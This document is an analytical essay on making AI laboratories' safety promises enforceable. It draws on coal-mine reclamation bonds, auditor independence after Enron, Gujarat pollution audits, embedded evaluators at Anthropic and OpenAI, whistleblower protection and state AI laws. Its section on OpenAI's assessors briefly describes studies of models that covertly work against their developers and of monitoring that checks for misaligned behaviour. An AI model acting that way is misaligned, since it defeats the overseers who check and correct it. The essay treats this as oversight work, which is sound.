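American coal mining shows how bonds work in practice. Since 1977 federal law has required mining companies to restore the land they dig up (called reclamation). To get a permit, a company must submit a restoration plan. The regulator, usually a state agency, estimates what it would cost to carry out the plan itself, and the company must guarantee that amount. If the company abandons the mine, the regulator collects the money and does the work. A company that restores the land must also show that the new vegetation has survived for five years, or ten in dry regions.

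*Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that regulators held about 10.2 billion dollars in guarantees for mine clean-up in 2017. About 76% were surety bonds, in which an insurer promises to pay the regulator in return for a fee from the mining company. Another 12% were collateral, such as cash or claims on property. The other 12% were self-bonds, in which the company itself promised to pay the clean-up costs and set nothing aside.

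The law let each state decide whether to accept self-bonds. OSMRE, the federal agency that oversees the system, wrote the rules in 1983. It judged that some coal companies were so sound that they were unlikely to go bankrupt, and it wanted tests simple enough for regulators to apply without hiring financial experts. Among other conditions, a company needed at least one of three things: a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least 10 million dollars, or 20 million dollars in fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth.

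In 1986 a petitioner complained that some companies could not afford their bonds, and OSMRE (1986) agreed to propose letting firms other than a parent company guarantee self-bonds. A company that struggles to buy a bond is a poor candidate for an exemption, because an insurer's reluctance to sell one may mean the regulator should worry too.

The three largest US coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. GAO puts their self-bonds at about $2 billion, and *Now is the time to end self bonding*, a report by the campaign group WORC, puts them at $2.3 billion. Alpha alone had about $676 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Alpha Natural Resources Reaches Deal with U.S. to Exit Bankruptcy, Clean-Up Mines* (2016). Wyoming had re-approved Arch for self-bonding four months before it filed, according to the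 American Geosciences Institute (2016).

According to GAO, the tests missed the danger because of how they were designed. They relied on past accounts, and they let a subsidiary qualify on its own figures while its parent was in trouble. The parent could then drain the subsidiary's assets. States often did not know how much a company had self-bonded in other states, so they could not tell whether it had passed the limit of a quarter of its net worth.

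Regulators who did spot the danger could do little about it. In 2015 Wyoming decided that one company no longer qualified for self-bonding and ordered it to replace a self-bond of 411 million dollars. The company went bankrupt without doing so. The state let it keep mining with no valid guarantee, because the company was more likely to pay for restoration if it stayed in operation. In exchange, Wyoming received a priority claim in any liquidation for 61 million dollars, about 15% of the bond.

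Taxpayers were luckier than these figures suggest. The Wyoming company replaced its self-bond about 17 months after the order, and by October 2017 the three large companies had replaced theirs or the federal government expected them to. But these replacements depended on the companies surviving bankruptcy. For more than a year, hundreds of millions of dollars in guarantees were worth only what a bankruptcy court might have awarded. OSMRE advised states in August 2016 to stop accepting new self-bonds but later withdrew the advice. GAO asked Congress to abolish self-bonds.

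### Bonds that were too small or too large to collect

Guarantees from outside parties also sometimes failed to cover the clean-up. Companies forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. GAO reports that the money was enough in about 52% of cases and too little in 22%, and that regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough in the rest. Sometimes the guarantor also failed. In Alabama, an insurer that had guaranteed $760,000 became insolvent, and by May 2017 the state had recovered only $127,000.

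Regulators can raise a bond when the estimated cost rises, but by then the company may be unable to pay. Utah recalculated one mine's costs in 2014 and asked for another $195,000. The operator had stopped mining in 2012 and gone bankrupt in 2013, and it never paid. An AI lab would pose the same problem after a power shift, because its bond would have to grow just when it was most tempted to refuse.

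West Virginia had deliberately set its bonds below the full cost of restoration, at 1,000 to 5,000 dollars an acre, and relied on a fund financed mainly by a coal tax to cover the difference. The West Virginia Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Special Reclamation Funds Report* (2021) estimated that the bonds covered only about 10% of the cost. The state had not changed the limits since 2001. Companies could also lower their bonds by winning awards for good restoration work, so reputation replaced some of the money they would otherwise have had to post. Two companies with such discounts later forfeited 41 permits. On nine of those sites, the state had collected 952,880 dollars and already spent 4.5 million.

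One insurer, Indemnity National, backed 66.9% of the state's coal bonds by value, about $620 million. In March 2020, a company called ERP Environmental Fund laid off its staff and abandoned its mines. Indemnity had guaranteed about $125 million of ERP's obligations, but Mining Connection, a trade publication, reported clean-up costs of more than $230 million. The regulator feared that collecting on the bonds would bankrupt Indemnity and, with it, the state's clean-up fund, so it asked a court to appoint a receiver to run ERP instead.

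According to ProPublica's *West Virginians Could Get Stuck Cleaning Up Coal Industry Messes*, auditors had repeatedly questioned the programme's funding over 40 years, and the legislature's leaders responded to the latest audit by asking Washington for 8 billion dollars. A regulator that would suffer from a forfeiture may never declare one, and a company that knows this has less reason to keep its promise.

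### A laboratory that pledges its own shares

A laboratory short of cash might offer its own shares as a bond. This resembles self-bonding, because the value of the security depends on the value of the company. Suppose a laboratory worth 100 billion dollars places 8% of its shares in escrow. If breaking its promise raised its value by 2 billion, the escrowed shares would be worth 8.16 billion. With a 25% chance of detection, the owners would lose 2.04 billion on average, just enough to deter them.

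Now suppose the company loses most of its customers to a competitor and its value falls to 10 billion. Even with the 2 billion gain from an early start, the pledged shares would be worth less than 1 billion, and the expected loss would be about a quarter of a billion. The gain might save the company. The bond would shrink just when the company most wanted to cheat, as the coal companies' guarantees did when coal prices fell.

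A share bond grows in value if the company succeeds, so Patell and Guest's warning that large sums may come to seem trivial applies to cash bonds instead. If the laboratory's value rose to 1 trillion dollars, the same 8% stake would deter a gain of up to about 20 billion. The stake would still fail to deter a breach if the gain grew much faster than the company's value, for example if an early start were worth 20 billion to a laboratory still worth 100 billion. A laboratory could reasonably post both shares and cash, so that the bond keeps some of its value if the shares fall.

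### Who gains from a forfeiture

Whoever would receive a forfeited bond has a reason to want the promise broken, or at least to claim that it was. Paying the 8 billion dollars to rivals would compensate them for lost ground, but an accusation would then be worth 800 million dollars on average to a rival with even a 10% chance of persuading the arbitrators. Williamson saw the same problem with hostages. The best hostage is precious to the giver but of little use to the holder, so he advised that a king who loves two daughters equally should give up the less beautiful one, whom the captor will be less tempted to keep.

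Paying the money to a charity avoids enriching a rival, but the laboratory may like the charity. If the laboratory's managers value each dollar the charity receives at 50 cents, forfeiting $8 billion hurts them only as much as losing $4 billion, and the bond would have to be twice as large to deter them equally. The contract might instead split the money among many recipients chosen by someone other than the laboratory, with each share too small to be worth lobbying for. Neither the holder nor the arbitrators should receive any of the money, and the arbitrators must be independent of both sides.

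The amount of proof the contract requires before the money is paid also matters. Some guarantees pay whenever the beneficiary asks. Edward Owen Engineering, an English firm supplying greenhouses to Libya, had a bank give its customer a guarantee of this kind for about 50,000 pounds. The customer did not provide the letter of credit the contract called for, so the firm cancelled the deal, and the customer then demanded the guaranteed money. In 1977 the English Court of Appeal held that the bank had to pay unless there was clear fraud. A laboratory would be rash to accept such terms with billions at stake. But if the accuser must prove every point in court, the case could last longer than the AI race.

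Cash in escrow discourages delay better than a fine does. A company that owes a fine keeps the money while it appeals, so it gains by prolonging the case. If the bank keeps the bond until the arbitrators decide, each year of argument costs the laboratory another 400 million dollars. An innocent laboratory would bear that cost too, so the contract should set a deadline for the decision. It should also scale the penalty to the seriousness of the breach, because arbitrators who can only take all 8 billion dollars or nothing may be reluctant to punish a run that started two days early.

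### What AI developers have put up

By late 2026, no leading AI developer appears to have announced a deposit that it would lose by breaking a safety promise. No money backed the White House commitments, the Seoul pledges or Anthropic's six-week delay. Most of the devices that exist for AI, or that researchers have proposed, serve a different purpose.

Insurance is the option closest to ordinary business practice. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that developers of dangerous systems should have to carry liability insurance. This would ease the judgment-proof problem, because victims could collect more than the company owned. Companies have little reason to buy enough cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with 30,000 dollars who insures against a loss of 100,000 spends seven-tenths of the premium covering losses he would never have paid himself.

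Compulsory insurance can make companies more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions and charge careless companies more. Shavell showed that if the insurer can't observe them, compulsory insurance can make companies less careful. An uninsured electricity company with 200 million dollars risks losing all of it, but once it holds a policy for 1 billion it may skip safety inspections. Insurers also generally refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing, which would include a laboratory starting a forbidden run, so insurance is better suited to accidents than to broken promises.

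The available insurance cover is also small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to 300 million dollars in cover for new AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. It added that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims, which would amount to a self-bond.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in more capital. Investors put money into a trust and earn high interest, but if a specified disaster happens, the trust pays their money to the bond's sponsor. Most of these bonds cover storms and earthquakes. The insurer Beazley arranged the first for cyberattacks in January 2023, for $45 million. An AI laboratory that looked reckless would have to pay more interest, so the rates could reveal how risky investors think each laboratory is. But investors would lose the money instead of the laboratory, so a breach would hurt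 the laboratory only by raising the interest on its next bond.

The Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed in a 2020 report of that name, would reduce the gain from cheating. A developer would promise in advance to give away much of any profits so large that only a transformative AI breakthrough could produce them. If a clause took half of all yearly profit above 1% of world output, now more than 1 trillion dollars, it would halve the value of winning beyond that point, and so halve the bond needed to deter cheating for that part of the gain. It would not reduce a gain of 2 billion dollars, which is far below the threshold. Like any promise that falls due after a power shift, it is also weak because the company would have to pay when it was hardest to compel.

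Escrow would directly penalize a broken promise, and Patell and Guest list it among the more speculative ways for a state to bind itself. Laboratories have probably avoided it mainly because nobody requires it. Coal companies posted bonds because they could not get permits otherwise. A laboratory that volunteered would pay $400 million a year that its competitors did not, and would risk losing $8 billion to a mistaken finding of breach. Most current promises are also too vague for a bank to act on. For instance, no arbitrator could rule on whether Anthropic was satisfied with its progress during its delay.

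Still, a bond need not supply the whole penalty. If resignations would already cost the laboratory 0.8 billion dollars on average, as in the earlier example, the bond has to supply only the other 1.2 billion. With a 25% chance of detection, that takes a bond of 4.8 billion instead of 8 billion. A bond of 100 million would cost 5 million a year to carry and would deter a breach only if the gain was under 25 million. But to post it, the laboratory would have to write terms that a bank could enforce and find arbitrators its rivals accepted.

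## Letting outsiders check and punish

Outside enforcement of any promise involves detection, declaration and punishment. Detection is finding out what the laboratory did. Declaration is stating, with enough authority to be believed, that this broke the promise. Punishment is imposing the loss. If a laboratory posts a bond and then starts its training run early, somebody has to find out, and somebody has to rule that this broke the promise, before a bank can pay out the bond. People who call for "oversight" often treat the three jobs as one, so a company that lets in an inspector can seem to have accepted a penalty as well.

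Supervisors had found many problems at Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender, before it failed in March 2023. When the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision that April, it counted 31 unresolved warnings to the bank about its safety and soundness, about three times as many as comparable banks had. Supervisors did not tell depositors about the warnings, which were confidential, and did not force the bank's managers to act in time.

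Outsiders can also publish their findings without having the power to punish. In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). METR judged that the section on the danger of AI automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the text, but had no power to fine the company or stop it from releasing a model.

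In the basic test, p × L > G, the chance p covered detection and declaration, and the loss L then followed automatically. If punishment is uncertain too, the test becomes

d × c × s × L > G,

where d is the chance that someone detects the breach, c the chance that someone then declares it, and s the chance that someone then imposes the loss. For the invented laboratory, which would gain 2 billion dollars by starting early, some illustrative figures are as follows.

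| Detection | Declaration | Punishment | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 40 billion dollars |
| 90% | 50% | 20% | 22 billion |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 12 billion |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 3 billion |

The chances multiply, so the smallest one usually has the most room for improvement. In the top row, perfect detection would halve the loss required, while raising the chance of punishment to 80% would cut it to a quarter. Most of what AI companies have offered outsiders since September 2026 improves detection.

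### Auditors whom the client chooses and pays

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships that its own executives had set up. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts throughout. Some people at Andersen had seen at least part of the problem, but the firm did not disclose it. Carl Bass, who belonged to the group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult questions, objected to several of Enron's accounting methods. Enron's managers complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

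Enron paid Andersen 52 million dollars in 2000, 25 million for the audit and 27 million for consulting and other work. That was a small sum for a firm with worldwide revenue of about 9 billion, so by Klein and Leffler's reasoning Andersen should have protected its reputation. But the career of the partner who ran the Enron account depended on this one client. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach 100 million dollars a year, and kept it.

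An auditor's promise to tell the truth must pass the same test as a laboratory's promise. Suppose an auditor makes 10 million dollars a year in profit from the invented laboratory, which will drop the auditor after one unfavourable report. With a discount factor of 0.9, those future profits are worth 90 million dollars today, and an honest report would forfeit them. If a false report has a 10% chance of being exposed, the auditor must stand to lose more than 900 million dollars from exposure for honesty to be more profitable.

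A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice, not of bad auditing, because its staff had destroyed Enron documents as an investigation approached. Clients left, Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August, and the firm of some 85,000 people broke up. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. A penalty that destroys the offender is also hard to use again. When prosecutors pursued KPMG over illegal tax shelters that year, they settled for a fine and supervision, and many observers thought they feared reducing the number of large accounting firms from four to three.

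Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and set up a public board to inspect the auditors, but the audited company still pays the auditor's fee.

### What happened when factories lost the choice

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment on this conflict of interest. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many factories to commission a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the findings to the state's pollution regulator. The economists and the regulator randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a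 new system for two years, while the rest stayed on the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so no plant could choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. The auditors received a flat fee from a central fund instead of from the plant. Soon after the auditors visited, engineers from independent colleges measured the same chimneys again at a random sample of the plants, which the researchers called back-checking. In the second year, auditors were paid more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

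Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (the dust and soot in smoke), while back-checks put the share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a plant met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems were more honest in the plants where the new rules applied, so the difference did not come from recruiting better people.

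Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, a modest drop relative to how much emissions vary from plant to plant. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters. The regulator could already close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, but it tended to keep those penalties for extreme cases, so accurate reports gave the worst polluters the strongest reason to cut emissions. If the regulator had been unable to act on the reports, more honest auditing might not have reduced pollution.

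The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so it can't show which had the largest effect. The regulator adopted random assignment for its ordinary audits in 2015.

Gujarat had many competent audit firms, but few organisations can assess a frontier AI model. Random assignment could still work on a small scale. Each year, half a dozen approved assessors could draw lots for half a dozen laboratories, with their fees coming from a common fund that every laboratory pays into. Back-checks are harder to copy. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two experts may honestly disagree about whether a laboratory's safeguards are adequate. A second assessor could more easily check whether a particular training run has begun, using a data centre's records.

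### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its one-page text sets out four layers of control that companies should establish. The table below follows Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and shows the gaps at each layer.

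| Layer | What the companies agreed to | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems | What counts as adequate control |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | How quickly they must fix them |
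| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Who qualifies, what they test, and whether anyone publishes the result |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

The first three layers are meant to detect broken promises. The board committee comes closest to being able to punish them, but its members are directors of the company that broke the promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review notes that it creates no penalty, no supervising agency and no duty to publish audits, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed its audit.

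Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, describes two ways an audit could satisfy the accord and still mean little (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The evaluator might have helped design the controls it is testing, or it might agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the major risks. Schellman sells this kind of assessment and would gain from rules that require qualified assessors, but both weaknesses are plain from the accord's wording.

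A more basic gap is that the accord's auditors examine only a company's controls over its models. A laboratory with excellent controls could pass every audit and still start a training run it had promised to postpone.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that administration officials met representatives of the companies on 3 December and announced some dates. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but only say they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance. The signatories therefore have deadlines for setting up the system, but none for an auditor's first finding. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility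 Accord* (2026) adds that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about the start of February. The signers acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord requires. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on every leading developer to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators would report incidents, assess how models are trained, and verify that companies follow their "safety practices and commitments".

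It matters that outside evaluators can work inside AI companies, because testing a finished model comes too late to catch many dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example, since the trouble arose long before a release. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. Inside access matters even more for checking a promise not to start a training run, because a breach would be months old by the time there was a finished model to test.

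Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR this access. The six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that they may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six are isolated even from METR researchers working on other Anthropic projects.

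Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing what it removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the terms. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets, and a source told it that Anthropic had since become more open.

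The terms were soon tested when METR published its assessment, on 5 November, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met a safety threshold on this issue. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the removed material had more than one plausible interpretation.

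Readers therefore know that METR saw more than it could show. This improves on a company's own report, but readers must still rely on METR's judgement about the most important evidence. Removing evidence does less harm when the verdict is a yes or no. If METR could always publish whether a named training run had begun, rivals would have what they needed without seeing how the run worked. Anthropic could add that right with little downside. Without it, the date of a training run might be withheld as information that helps competitors.

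METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research* page. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about 71 million dollars in six months, so no laboratory can stop its work by withholding money. Its independence is still limited, because a laboratory can refuse it the access it needs to do this work.

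Someone writing as SE Gyges criticized the plan in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), before the evaluators arrived. Gyges argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority it grants. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

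Gyges is right about the revocable authority. The social ties matter less, because METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning and disclosed how much evidence the company removed. Neither act harmed Anthropic much, though. Nobody yet knows what METR would do, or what Anthropic would allow, if METR found that the company had broken a promise worth billions.

The laboratories' worries about secrets have some basis too. METR also has an agreement with OpenAI, so it is an attractive target for anyone who wants to steal from either company. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

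### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Goodfire examines the inner workings of models during training. METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans to test its monitoring again. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the accord.

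Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they may examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain those limits in public as essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

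OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, summarising a TechCrunch report). If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's staff messages on Slack. These details come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), where Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues that employees are the ones who tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

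Altman pledged "employee-like access" in September, and OpenAI has not kept that pledge. Mowshowitz (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he praises the choice of assessors and grants that OpenAI has plausibly met the looser terms of the accord. He suspects that the company is presenting the weaker commitment as the one it made. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. But Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than 5 billion dollars, which suggests it is not desperate to please OpenAI.

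As OpenAI describes them, the four assignments cover models and safeguards. Nobody has the job of checking whether the company has kept a promise to wait. An assessor with that job and the right to publish could have told rivals at once that OpenAI had resumed training in October. The company took three weeks to announce it. The fixed term is also a weakness, because an assessor who leaves after four months can't detect a breach in the fifth.

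### Making auditors compulsory

A company that invites an assessor can also decline to invite the next one. Legislators have tried to remove that choice in several ways. (Laws that bind developers to their own published frameworks work differently, because they punish a broken text whether or not anyone audits it.)

California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers or their models. Certified developers would have had a defence if sued over harm their models caused. This gives companies a reason to seek certification, but a developer that can choose among several certifiers will be drawn to the most lenient, as Gujarat's factories were. The state would have to police the certifiers, as the American board set up after Enron inspects accounting firms. Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced the same year, would have addressed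 this problem by making AI auditors register with the state, which would publish the register and take reports of their misconduct.

Illinois Senate Bill 315 requires large developers of frontier models to undergo independent audits. Such a requirement guards against companies skipping audits, but it does much less to stop them from hiring a friendly auditor unless the rules also specify who chooses the auditor.

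*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House proposal called the FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators, and that OpenAI supports it. In November Amodei also proposed making audits and embedded evaluators part of federal law. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial reason to support such a law, because it would impose on their competitors a burden that the two companies have already accepted. It would also make their own promises more believable, because neither company could then quietly remove its evaluators.

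Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026 modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA examines its members, can fine or expel them, and publishes its disciplinary decisions. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, supervises it. Expulsion is a serious penalty because the law generally requires firms that deal in shares with the public to belong. By contrast, a firm that left the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could go on selling chemicals. An AI standards body would have the same weakness unless governments or large customers refused to use models from companies outside it.

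Elon Musk has suggested that rival laboratories, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them. But they would also have an incentive to exaggerate what they found, and each laboratory would have to give its competitors a close look at its best work.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour unless rules also require companies to fix what the testers find. Courts may provide some of the missing punishment. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. An assessor's published findings could become evidence in such a case, which makes publishing them more powerful but also gives every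 laboratory a new reason to limit what its assessors may publish.

### Employees who report a breach

An employee may notice an early start before any assessor does, and she already works at the company, so having her there costs nothing extra. If she doesn't report it, the reason is usually fear for her job and her shares. In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at Enron, warned the chairman that the company's accounting could ruin it. Enron asked its lawyers about the risks of dismissing her, and one of them advised that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers.

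The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. It has covered Anthropic's staff since the company's shares began trading in November, but reporting a broken safety promise would be protected only if the promise also misled investors. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, addresses safety more directly. It forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the authorities, or managers able to act, about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports and tell those who use it how they are responding.

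The protection covers employees whose work is assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer who schedules training runs, even though that engineer would be the first to know if one started early. A laboratory could close this gap by using its contracts to extend the same protection to anyone who reports a breach of a named promise to its assessor.

Paying whistleblowers would also help. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives them between 10% and 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than 1 million dollars. In the earlier example, an employee who resigned over the early start would forfeit shares worth 3 million dollars. A reward of 10 million dollars would more than cover that loss and use only 0.125% of an 8 billion dollar bond. To discourage false reports, the bank should pay the reward only after the arbitrators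 confirm the breach.

Whistleblowers and embedded assessors are most useful together. An employee who knows of a breach may lack the standing to declare it, but she can tell an assessor, who has that standing and may not know where to look. In October METR proposed that developers let assessors interview staff in private. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo works against this, because an employee who isn't on the approved list can't discuss a breach with the assessors in any depth without involving OpenAI, the company she wants to report.

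### Judging an assessor's independence

Anthropic compares its arrangement with the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't send them away. They report to an authority that can order the bank to stop a practice or remove its managers. Many American banks pay fees to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines them, but the regulator sets the fees, so a bank can't use them as leverage. Even so, examiners can become less strict as they grow familiar with a bank. A 2009 review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from David Beim, a finance professor, concluded that the New York Fed's staff had become too deferential to the banks they supervised.

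A rival or member of the public can judge an assessor with five questions.

| Question | A strong answer | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor, and who can dismiss it? | A regulator, or a draw from an approved list | Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement |
| Who pays? | A common fund, at a fixed rate | METR takes no payment but depends on Anthropic for access |
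| What can it see? | Whatever the particular promise requires, including records and private interviews | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, without model architecture |
| What can it publish? | Its verdict, at a time of its choosing, with narrow removals of evidence | Its conclusions without a veto, though Anthropic removed most of the key evidence in November |
| What can it stop? | The promised act itself, until the assessor approves it | Nothing |

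An outside assessor needs both full access and the right to publish what it finds. Without the right to publish, it can find a problem but can't make it public. If its access is limited, it may publicly declare that all is well because nobody showed it the problem.

The power to stop a training run is the rarest, but a laboratory can come close to granting it through the wording of its promise. The rewritten version of Anthropic's delay promise does this by making pre-training wait until a named assessor publishes its approval. Starting a run without that approval breaks the promise, so outsiders only need to detect whether a run has started. The laboratory must not be able to keep replacing the assessor until one approves. It can prevent this by naming in the promise both the assessor and an outside body that will choose any successor.

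## Writing the promise into law

A laboratory that admits an assessor or posts a bond does so by choice and can usually withdraw later. A law applies whether or not the laboratory still agrees. It can also impose a penalty that the laboratory did not set, let a court demand documents and rule on what happened, and bind rivals. Binding rivals matters because Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly on the ground that a developer who pauses alone lets less careful ones set the pace.

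But legislators can repeal a law, postpone it or cut its penalties, and officials can decline to enforce it. Write q for the chance that the law is still in force, and that somebody enforces it, when the time comes to keep the promise. The test is then

p × q × L > G.

The hypothetical laboratory could gain 2 billion dollars by breaking its promise and has a 25% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed 8 billion dollars if the law is certain to last. If rivals think the law has only a 50% chance of lasting, the penalty must exceed 16 billion dollars.

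### Statutes that hold a company to its own text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, tests its models against them and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The company chooses the thresholds and how it responds to them, but it breaks the law if it departs from the published framework.

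A laboratory that wants this law to enforce its promise to wait must therefore put the promise in its framework. Anthropic announced its six-week delay in an essay, and Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. SB 53 could still apply to such an announcement, because another clause forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, wherever they make them. A company that falsely claimed to have postponed a run for safety could break that rule even if its framework never mentioned the run.

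The ban on false statements exempts those that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exemption. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said its framework's wording was ambiguous. An honest misreading might excuse a statement that the company had complied, but it would not obviously excuse leaving out a safeguard that the framework required. Courts may read the law differently.

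New York's RAISE Act will impose the same duty from 1 January 2027. Its maximum penalties are 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. California's SB 53 has a maximum of 1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue under it. New York's law also gives private parties no right to sue, so a rival that slowed down because it relied on a promise could not recover anything under either law.

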